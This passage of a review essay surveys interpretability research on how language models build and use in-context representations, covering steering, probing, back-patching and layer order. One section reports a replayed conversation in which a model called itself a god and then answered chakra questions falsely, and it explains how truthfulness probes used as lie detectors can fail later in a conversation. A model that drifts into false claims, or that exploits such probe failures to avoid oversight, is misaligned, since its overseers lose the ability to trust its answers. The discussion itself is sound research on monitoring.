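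The models differ as well. Park and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, the model that formed almost no map of the stated order. Yet they found that predictions shifted to the new order after enough examples. This gives little reason to think that stating an order always works better than showing it.

The distinction between stating the rule and giving examples is also less sharp than it sounds. In one version of the stated rule, each line names a pair, such as "Monday is immediately followed by Friday". A long list of example pairs contains nearly the same information, but it repeats each pair many times and doesn't include a statement that the old order no longer applies.

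Showing a structure in the prompt is enough for it to influence predictions in some way. Kowalyshyn and colleagues shifted a model's predictions from one graph to another by patching between random walks, though the model could have been recalling word pairs. However, the models Lepori and colleagues tested did much better at adaptive world modeling when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, though this also made the rule easier to find.

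Stating an order probably does make single steps easier, because the prompt then contains one clear line to consult. But the large models did so badly on longer moves that there is little sign it makes the whole structure easier to use. A direct test would teach one model the same order twice, once by stating the rule and once through examples, and then ask identical questions about moves of one, two and three steps. It would also need to patch the same layers and positions in both cases.

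### Concepts inferred from descriptions

*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which the model reads a description and names the thing described. The correct answer to "Earth's natural satellite", for example, is "moon". Each prompt started with up to 48 solved examples. Llama 3.1 70B got 75% right with one example and 88% with 24.

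They looked for a subspace that the middle and late layers share. For each layer from 38 to 79, they collected the last-token activations for many descriptions, then searched for directions in that layer along which the descriptions were arranged the same way as in the other layers. This gave a subspace of about 1,180 dimensions out of 8,192. With more examples, the arrangement of concepts within it became more similar between prompts with different examples.

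Let P be the projection onto this subspace at a given layer. Xu and colleagues made four kinds of edit:

| Edit | New activation |
|---|---|
| Restore | h_corrupt + P(h_clean − h_corrupt) |
| Ablate | h − Ph |
| Isolate | Ph |
| Transfer | h + the difference between two concepts, taken from another prompt |

They measured the effect on the log-probability of the right word instead of accuracy, so the results don't show how many answers changed.

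The researchers corrupted the description in the question, then restored only the part of the clean activation that lay in the subspace. This recovered 98% of the lost log-probability around layer 42 and still recovered 82% at layer 78. Restoring a random subspace of the same size recovered much less.

Ablation had a smaller effect. At the most sensitive layers, it lowered the log-probability by a little over 1. A fall of 1 multiplies a probability by about 0.37, so a word at 80% would drop to about 29%. *Emergent Structured Representations Support In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, the conference version, says in its abstract that ablation "significantly degrades performance". That is fair, but performance did not collapse, and ablation did less damage when the prompt had more examples. Keeping only the subspace preserved nearly all of the performance except in the last layers.

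The subspace is therefore close to sufficient but not strictly necessary. One likely reason is that later attention heads can read the description again and restore some of what the ablation removed. Xu and colleagues also suggest that the model computes the answer in partly redundant ways.

For the transfer, they took the difference between the activations for two concepts, such as "moon" and "lamp", in a prompt with one set of examples. They rotated it to fit the subspace of a prompt with different examples, using a rotation fitted on other concepts, and added it to the activation for "lamp" in that second prompt. Around layer 44, this shifted the log-probability difference between the two words by 17 in favour of "moon", which multiplies the odds of "moon" over "lamp" by more than ten million. The effect was nearly as large as when the difference came from the same prompt.

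This is strong evidence that the model uses the concept it has inferred, and that the concept takes a similar form after different examples. But both prompts ask for the same task, so the result shows only a modest kind of flexible use. The relations between concepts also come largely from training, where the model learned how a moon differs from a lamp, and the prompt only has to indicate which one is meant. In graph tracing, the relations come only from the prompt.

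The random control becomes less informative in smaller models. The subspace takes up 14% of the dimensions in Llama 3.1 70B, 31% in Llama 3.1 8B and 75% in Qwen2.5 3B. A random subspace of the same size in Qwen2.5 3B would therefore contain about three quarters of the variation, and random subspaces in that model often had effects at least as large as the chosen one's. Xu and colleagues take this to mean that small models rely on more diffuse representations, but such a large random subspace would have a large effect even if they didn't.

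### Estimates from a series of numbers

A model can also infer a quantity that the prompt never states. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). One list might have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation, or spread, of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution the numbers were drawn from.

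They recorded the activations at the commas, where the model predicts the next number. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the spread at 100, the activations lay along a smooth curve. Varying the spread at a fixed mean gave another curve, roughly at right angles to the first. Probes also distinguished nine means with 99% accuracy in the last layer.

When the mean of the list jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the mean of the model's predictions soon followed. The average of the whole list would have been only about 392 after 300 more numbers. The spread of the predictions first widened and then took about 300 tokens to return to 100, which is consistent with brief uncertainty about which distribution applied.

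Sarfati and colleagues then tried to turn an estimate of 300 into one of 500. Steering in a straight line, they added half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300:

h ← h + ½(m₇₀₀ − m₃₀₀)

Moving the activation in a straight line shifted the predicted mean towards 500 but made the spread much too large. Moving it along the curve through the average activations for 300, 350, 400 and so on also shifted the mean, but the spread stayed close to 100. The straight line cuts across the curve's bend, so it passes through activations that the model doesn't normally produce for any list with that spread.

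Nothing about normal distributions makes this inevitable. Up to a constant, the ideal score for a number x is −(x − μ)²/2σ², where μ is the mean and σ the spread. Averaging the scores for means of 300 and 700, with σ = 100, gives

−(x − 500)²/(2 × 100²) − 2

The constant −2 doesn't change the probabilities, so the result is the distribution with mean 500 and spread 100. If the model's scores had this ideal form and depended linearly on the activation, steering in a straight line would have worked perfectly. It failed, so the way this model encodes its estimate doesn't meet both conditions.

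The result of steering along the curve is less surprising. The curve passes through the average activation for lists with a mean of 500, so steering to that point amounts to patching in that average. One would then expect the model to predict a mean near 500.

Here too, a direction that is good for decoding the mean is not necessarily good for changing it alone. When Sarfati and colleagues steered along the difference between the probe directions for 300 and 700, which separate the two means very well, the spread again changed. Combining the directions for intermediate means worked better, but only between about 300 and 500.

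Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, 2026) found the same contrast in Llama 3.1 8B with weekdays, months, letters and ages. When they steered along the curve from one day to another, the model's preferred answer passed through the days in between. When they steered along a straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and unrelated words sometimes gained more probability than any day. They also report this correspondence for graphs learned in context. For the four familiar sequences, though, the curve again runs through the average activation for each answer, so the method itself partly explains why the model passes through those answers.

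*The Shape of Beliefs* steered the model at its last layer, where an edit is bound to change the prediction. This is the experiment's weakest point, because it shows the shape of an almost finished prediction but not how earlier layers use an estimate to produce one. Wurgaft and colleagues intervened only slightly earlier, at layer 28 of 32, so much the same doubt applies to their result.

A more informative experiment would edit the estimate at the commas in the middle layers and then ask the model a different question, such as whether most of the numbers are above 600. If the answer followed the edited estimate rather than the numbers in the list, that would be evidence that the model can use the estimate flexibly.

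## Why would a model hold information that it does not use?

Models readily use some information from the prompt, such as which country goes with which name, but the open models tested so far make little use of the word map in a new task. The map may form in layers that the model can barely access when it processes later words, or using the map may not have helped the model during training. The model may also encode the information differently as the context changes, so that a researcher's probe misses it and the information only looks unused.

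### Structure that forms too late

Information moves from one token to a later one only through attention heads. A head in layer m reads the earlier token's vector as it stood after layer m − 1, so it cannot read anything that layer m or a higher layer adds to that vector.

Suppose a 32-layer model completes its word map after layer 26. At every later token, only the heads in layers 27–32 can read the finished map, because the heads in layers 1–26 read the vector for "city" before the map is complete.

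Six layers could in principle be enough for adaptive world modeling. In layer 27, heads at "cat" in a rule example could read the places of "ink" and "cat" from the walk, and the MLP could compute the move between them. In layer 28, heads at the last token could read that move and the place of "city". In layer 29, a head could find the word two steps below "city" and copy "wing". But the model would need heads that do these jobs in this order within these few layers.

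The limit applies only between tokens. At "city", layers 27–32 still process the vector that contains the finished map, so a model could use a late map to predict the next word. To use the map a few tokens later, it would have to retrieve it through attention. This fits the gap that Lepori and colleagues found when they interrupted the walk, although a failure to recall word pairs would also explain the gap.

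Lepori and colleagues chose their context lengths by how clear the map was in the last and third-to-last layers. Later tokens cannot use the output of the last layer, and only the last two layers can use the output of the third-to-last. The researchers therefore confirmed a map that later tokens had little opportunity to use.

However, the map may not always form so late. In the smallest Qwen3 model that Matsutani and colleagues tested, the probe for neighbouring words did about as well in a middle layer as in the last. The model therefore had many layers left in which to use at least the links between words when processing later tokens, so layer order alone is unlikely to explain its failure.

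Written reasoning avoids the limit because each word the model writes re-enters the network at the first layer. This may be part of why writing out each step helped so much with the redefined week that David and Fomin tested.

### Feeding late activations back into earlier layers

If information arrives too late, moving it to an earlier layer should help. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tried this with facts models had learned in training. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from "Imagine" to John Lennon, then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Biran and colleagues decoded activations by copying them into a second prompt that leads the model to describe what they represent. In the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B, the intermediate answer first became decodable at layer 7.7 on average, and the final answer at layer 16.9. By then, the model may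 have passed the layers that store the second fact.

"Hopping Too Late" examined two-step queries that a model got wrong even though it could answer each step separately. Its method, back-patching, takes an activation from a late layer and inserts it at the same token in an earlier layer during a second run of the same prompt. Depending on the model and token, this produced the right answer for 32–66% of these queries.

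Those figures count a query as fixed if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so it has many chances to reach the right answer by luck. Biran and colleagues did not compare back-patching with inserting unrelated activations. Their evidence that queries fail because the first step happens late is also mixed. In four of the six models, the intermediate answer appeared up to three layers later in failed queries than in successful ones, but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier.

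Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, applied the idea to information in the prompt. They gave Gemma 2 9B the text "I am holding a fishing rod. I see a bank", added irrelevant sentences, and asked whether the bank was a geographical feature or a financial institution. They proposed that the model fails when the question's tokens attend to "bank" before earlier layers have determined its meaning.

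To find out when this reading takes place, they blocked attention to the sentence about fishing in five layers at a time. Accuracy fell only when the blocked layers were in about the first half of the network, up to roughly layer 20. Improving the vector for "bank" after that point should therefore come too late to help.

They then back-patched the vector for "bank". This raised accuracy on ambiguous words by more than 30 points from a baseline of 50%. The model succeeded only if it answered both versions of the question correctly. Holding the inserted vector fixed through the layers in between worked about as well, so the benefit came mainly from earlier access to the information, not from extra processing.

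But they too searched for the best layers separately for each pair of questions, and no single pair of layers came close to the 30-point gain. To check whether the gain was luck, they made small random changes to the activations many times per question, but this helped only slightly. These changes were 1% or 5% of the activation's size, so they may have disturbed the model much less than a vector from a distant layer would.

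Serval (2026), in *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?*, used a stricter control, inserting a late activation from another prompt with a different answer. Copying activations from layer 16 to layer 13 gave the right answer to 36.7% of two-step questions, compared with 29.0% for the control. On 420 new questions, the same pair of layers beat the control by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 12.1). A second pair did well in one run but showed no gain on the new questions. Back-patching therefore seems to have a real effect here, but a much smaller one than the searches over all layers suggest.

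Models do not always work through such questions one step at a time. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the expected order in two-step questions but not in longer ones. In four-step questions, Llama 3 8B's final answer became decodable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate answer at layer 5.6. They suggest that the words of the question can trigger the final answer directly, through associations learned in training. Arbitrary words on a grid have no such associations, so a model would have more trouble answering if its map of the grid formed late.

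Language models have difficulty combining two facts even when both are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models three people's birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, then asked for a year they could work out only by combining one of the birth years with one of the statements. No model reliably beat guessing (33.3%), even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training. When one lookup was enough, every model scored at least 99.1%. Finding the last word of a walk and then recalling what followed it also takes two lookups. The models might fail because they get the first result too late to use it in a second lookup, or because they never learned to use it that way.

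Changing the architecture gives more direct evidence that layer order matters. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, describes "back-attention", which gives lower layers access to what higher layers computed at other tokens and substantially improved accuracy on multi-step questions. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) studies looped models, which run the same layers several times, so the lower layers can work with what the upper layers produced on the previous pass. Both changes also add computation, which may explain part of the benefit.

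### Do late layers still read earlier words?

A map that is complete after layer 26 is useful only if the remaining layers still gather information from earlier tokens. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) tested whether they do in three 32-layer models. They replaced the vector for "Italy" in the question "What is the capital of Italy?" with the vector for "France" from another prompt. The swap changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris" when made in the lower layers but had no effect in the top third.

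On questions about capitals, replacing the vectors at all earlier tokens with random ones did not hurt performance when done in about the top 30% of layers. A map that is complete only after layer 26 is completed within that range.

Other tasks depend on earlier tokens until later layers. When a fourth model, trained for mathematics, solved simple sums, random vectors were harmless only in the top 10% of layers. When Mistral 7B answered questions about a paragraph, even stopping further processing of the earlier tokens reduced accuracy if done before layer 30.

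When a model copies a name from the prompt, much of the reading happens in its late layers. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, let only a limited block of layers in Qwen3-8B read a name such as "Einstein". The model never produced the name when the block was in the first half of the 36 layers, but often did when it was in the second half. The layers that mattered most were around layer 20 and at the end of the network.

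The copying results show that late layers can still read earlier tokens, but not that the model uses this ability for word maps. A name is available from the first layer on, and copying it takes a single step. A word map may have only just formed when a late layer reads it, and using it then takes several more steps.

### Information that training gives no reason to read

Training changes a model's weights to make the correct next words more probable. Let h = r + av again, where a is the strength of some property along the direction v. If no later step responds to a, changing it leaves every predicted probability the same. The derivative of the training loss with respect to a is then zero, so training does not directly strengthen or remove the property. It can persist as a side effect of something useful, as the word map may be a side effect of previous-token heads.

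Information can also be useful at only one token. At the token "city", the late layers have to represent "ink" and "air" as likely next words. Once the model has made that prediction, it may never need this information again.

On this account, models should learn to use structure that often helps predict ordinary text. Readers of stories and articles often have to keep track of who lives where, which may be why models use the marks that bind names to places. Very little text contains a random walk over arbitrary words followed by a rule about positions on the graph. If the account is right, a modest amount of training on such tasks should be enough to make a model use its map of the graph.

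In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) studied how decoding and use develop during training in six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Xun tested the models on four kinds of task at eight points in training, from step 1,000 to step 143,000. At each point, Xun trained a probe to predict the right answer from the activations, then steered the model along the probe's direction. Steering counted as effective if it changed the right answer's lead in logits more than random vectors of the same length did.

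From step 1,000 onward, the probes scored at least 0.990 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 12-billion-parameter model's own answers rose from 0.524 to 0.909 only at the end of training. Steering had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, it made the right answer less likely. In the remaining one, it made the right answer more likely, but the effect was gone by the next checkpoint. About two of the 48 would show a clear effect by chance.

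Xun's claim that representations become readable "before they become causal" fits the idea that information can exist long before a model uses it, but the evidence is weak. Steering hardly worked even at the end, so Xun found no point at which the representations became causal. The probes were also nearly perfect at the first checkpoint, so the experiment could not have shown anything else developing earlier. At that stage the probes may have been detecting simple features of the wording, which Xun did not test by probing an untrained network.

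The steering test was not very sensitive either. The largest effect in any model was 0.016 logits, but the measurement noise was 0.029 in the model with 6.9 billion parameters and 0.033 in the largest one. In those two models, the test would not have detected effects of the size seen in smaller models.

The size of a fixed-length push relative to the model's activations also changes during training. In the largest model, the typical size of activations along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end, so a push of length 1 went from 26 times the typical size to less than half of it. This is less of a concern because Xun reports that stronger pushes had no effect either. But the models may have used other directions, as Qwen3 14B may have done in the steering tests by Sakata and colleagues.

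A model can also keep information that it no longer uses. This may have happened with part of speech in one of the models that Wang and colleagues followed. A representation that seems unused in a finished model may have mattered earlier in training.

### A code that changes during a conversation

Both of these explanations hold only if the researcher is looking in the right place. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, show why that is not guaranteed. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions followed by each possible answer, and trained a probe on the activation at "Yes" or "No" to tell factual answers from non-factual ones.

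The result is summarised as a margin, which is the probe's score for the factual answer minus its score for the non-factual one, added up over the questions. A negative margin means that the probe gives the non-factual answers higher scores overall.

After the user declared it "opposite day" and the model gave two false answers, the margin for new science questions went from positive to negative. The probe might only have learned which answer the model was expected to give, so Lampinen and colleagues trained a new probe on both normal and opposite-day prompts.

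They then replayed two existing conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a model discussed its own consciousness. In the other, a model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The new probe's margin stayed positive for general science questions but turned negative for questions about each conversation's topic. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was being argued. A science-fiction story had much less effect, and the smallest model they tested, with 4 billion parameters, changed little.

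The model's answers also changed after that conversation. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%. The direction may therefore have kept its meaning, with the probe still tracking the answer that suited the model's current role. Training on opposite-day prompts rules out one version of this explanation, but not every kind of role-play.

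Steering gives better evidence that the effect of a direction can change. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a separate direction at the token just before the answer, where it predicted whether the answer should be "Yes". With no earlier conversation, steering the model along this direction made it say "Yes" more often. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made it say "No" more often. After the consciousness conversation, the steering had much the same effect as it did with no earlier conversation.

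The weights were the same throughout, so something else in the context must have changed how later layers responded to the push. But this is one reversal in two conversations, and it involves a different direction and a different token from the factuality probe. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the model uses the factuality representation itself.

### How a fixed probe can mislead

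Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and the prompt has a property, a, equal to either 1 or −1. Early in the prompt, the model stores a in the first coordinate, and a researcher trains a probe to read it there. Three things could happen later.

| Where the model now writes a | Result from the old probe | Result of deleting the first coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate, same sign | Correct | a is lost |
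| First coordinate, opposite sign | Always wrong | a is lost |
| Second coordinate | No better than guessing | a remains |

If the property is now encoded in the second coordinate, the old probe won't detect it and deleting the old direction will have no effect. The property will seem absent or unused, even if later layers use it in its new position. Averaging can also hide an effect whose direction varies between conversations. If an intervention makes "Yes" 20 percentage points more likely in half of all conversations and 20 points less likely in the other half, its average effect is zero, even though it affects the model every time.

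Researchers can also make the opposite mistake. The first coordinate may still contain a copy of *a* after the later layers have switched to using the second. The probe then works as well as before, so a researcher who showed that the model used the first coordinate early in the prompt might wrongly assume that it still does. To avoid both mistakes, researchers need to fit a new probe and repeat the intervention in the context they want to draw conclusions about.

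Xun concludes that the results support using probes as warning systems "strongly and unconditionally", but those probes worked on short, controlled tasks. A lie detector fitted to short prompts could classify a false claim as factual after a long conversation. Testing it on general questions late in the conversation might not reveal the problem, because in Gemma the probe still worked on those while it failed on questions about the topic under discussion. The test would need to include questions about that topic with known answers.

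### Telling the explanations apart

A change in how the model encodes the word map is the least likely explanation for why it doesn't use the map. A transformer computes the vectors at the words of the walk before it reaches the rule examples, and later tokens cannot alter them, so the map at those words stays the same when the task changes. The encoding could still differ where the same words appear again. Lepori and colleagues found a weaker map there using Dirichlet energy, which depends only on the distances between vectors. Rotating or reversing a whole map leaves those distances unchanged, so this would not explain their result.

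Solved demonstrations make simple versions of the other two explanations harder to defend. They add neither layers nor training, yet removing the map did relatively more damage when Matsutani and colleagues included them. Unless the extra damage has another cause, the models must already have some ability to use information about the graph. Layer order could still matter if demonstrations lead the model to form or read the map somewhere more accessible.

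A good experiment would start with a model that forms a clear map but fails at adaptive world modeling. Researchers would save the vectors at the walk's words from a late layer and insert them at the same words in an earlier layer. As a control, they would insert late-layer vectors from a walk that used the same words in different places. If layer order is the obstacle, the model's answers should match whichever map the researchers insert, even the wrong one from the control. They should choose the layers on one set of prompts and test them on another, because searching for the best pair on each prompt would inflate the result.

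If this fails, there may be no trained mechanism for reading the map, or the early layers may be unable to interpret late activations. A second test would freeze every layer up to the one where the map is complete and train only the layers above it, using new words and layouts throughout. If the model then solved layouts it had never seen, and deleting the map made it fail again, the layers above would have been sufficient and lacked only training. If it failed, but training all the layers worked, layer order would be the more likely obstacle.
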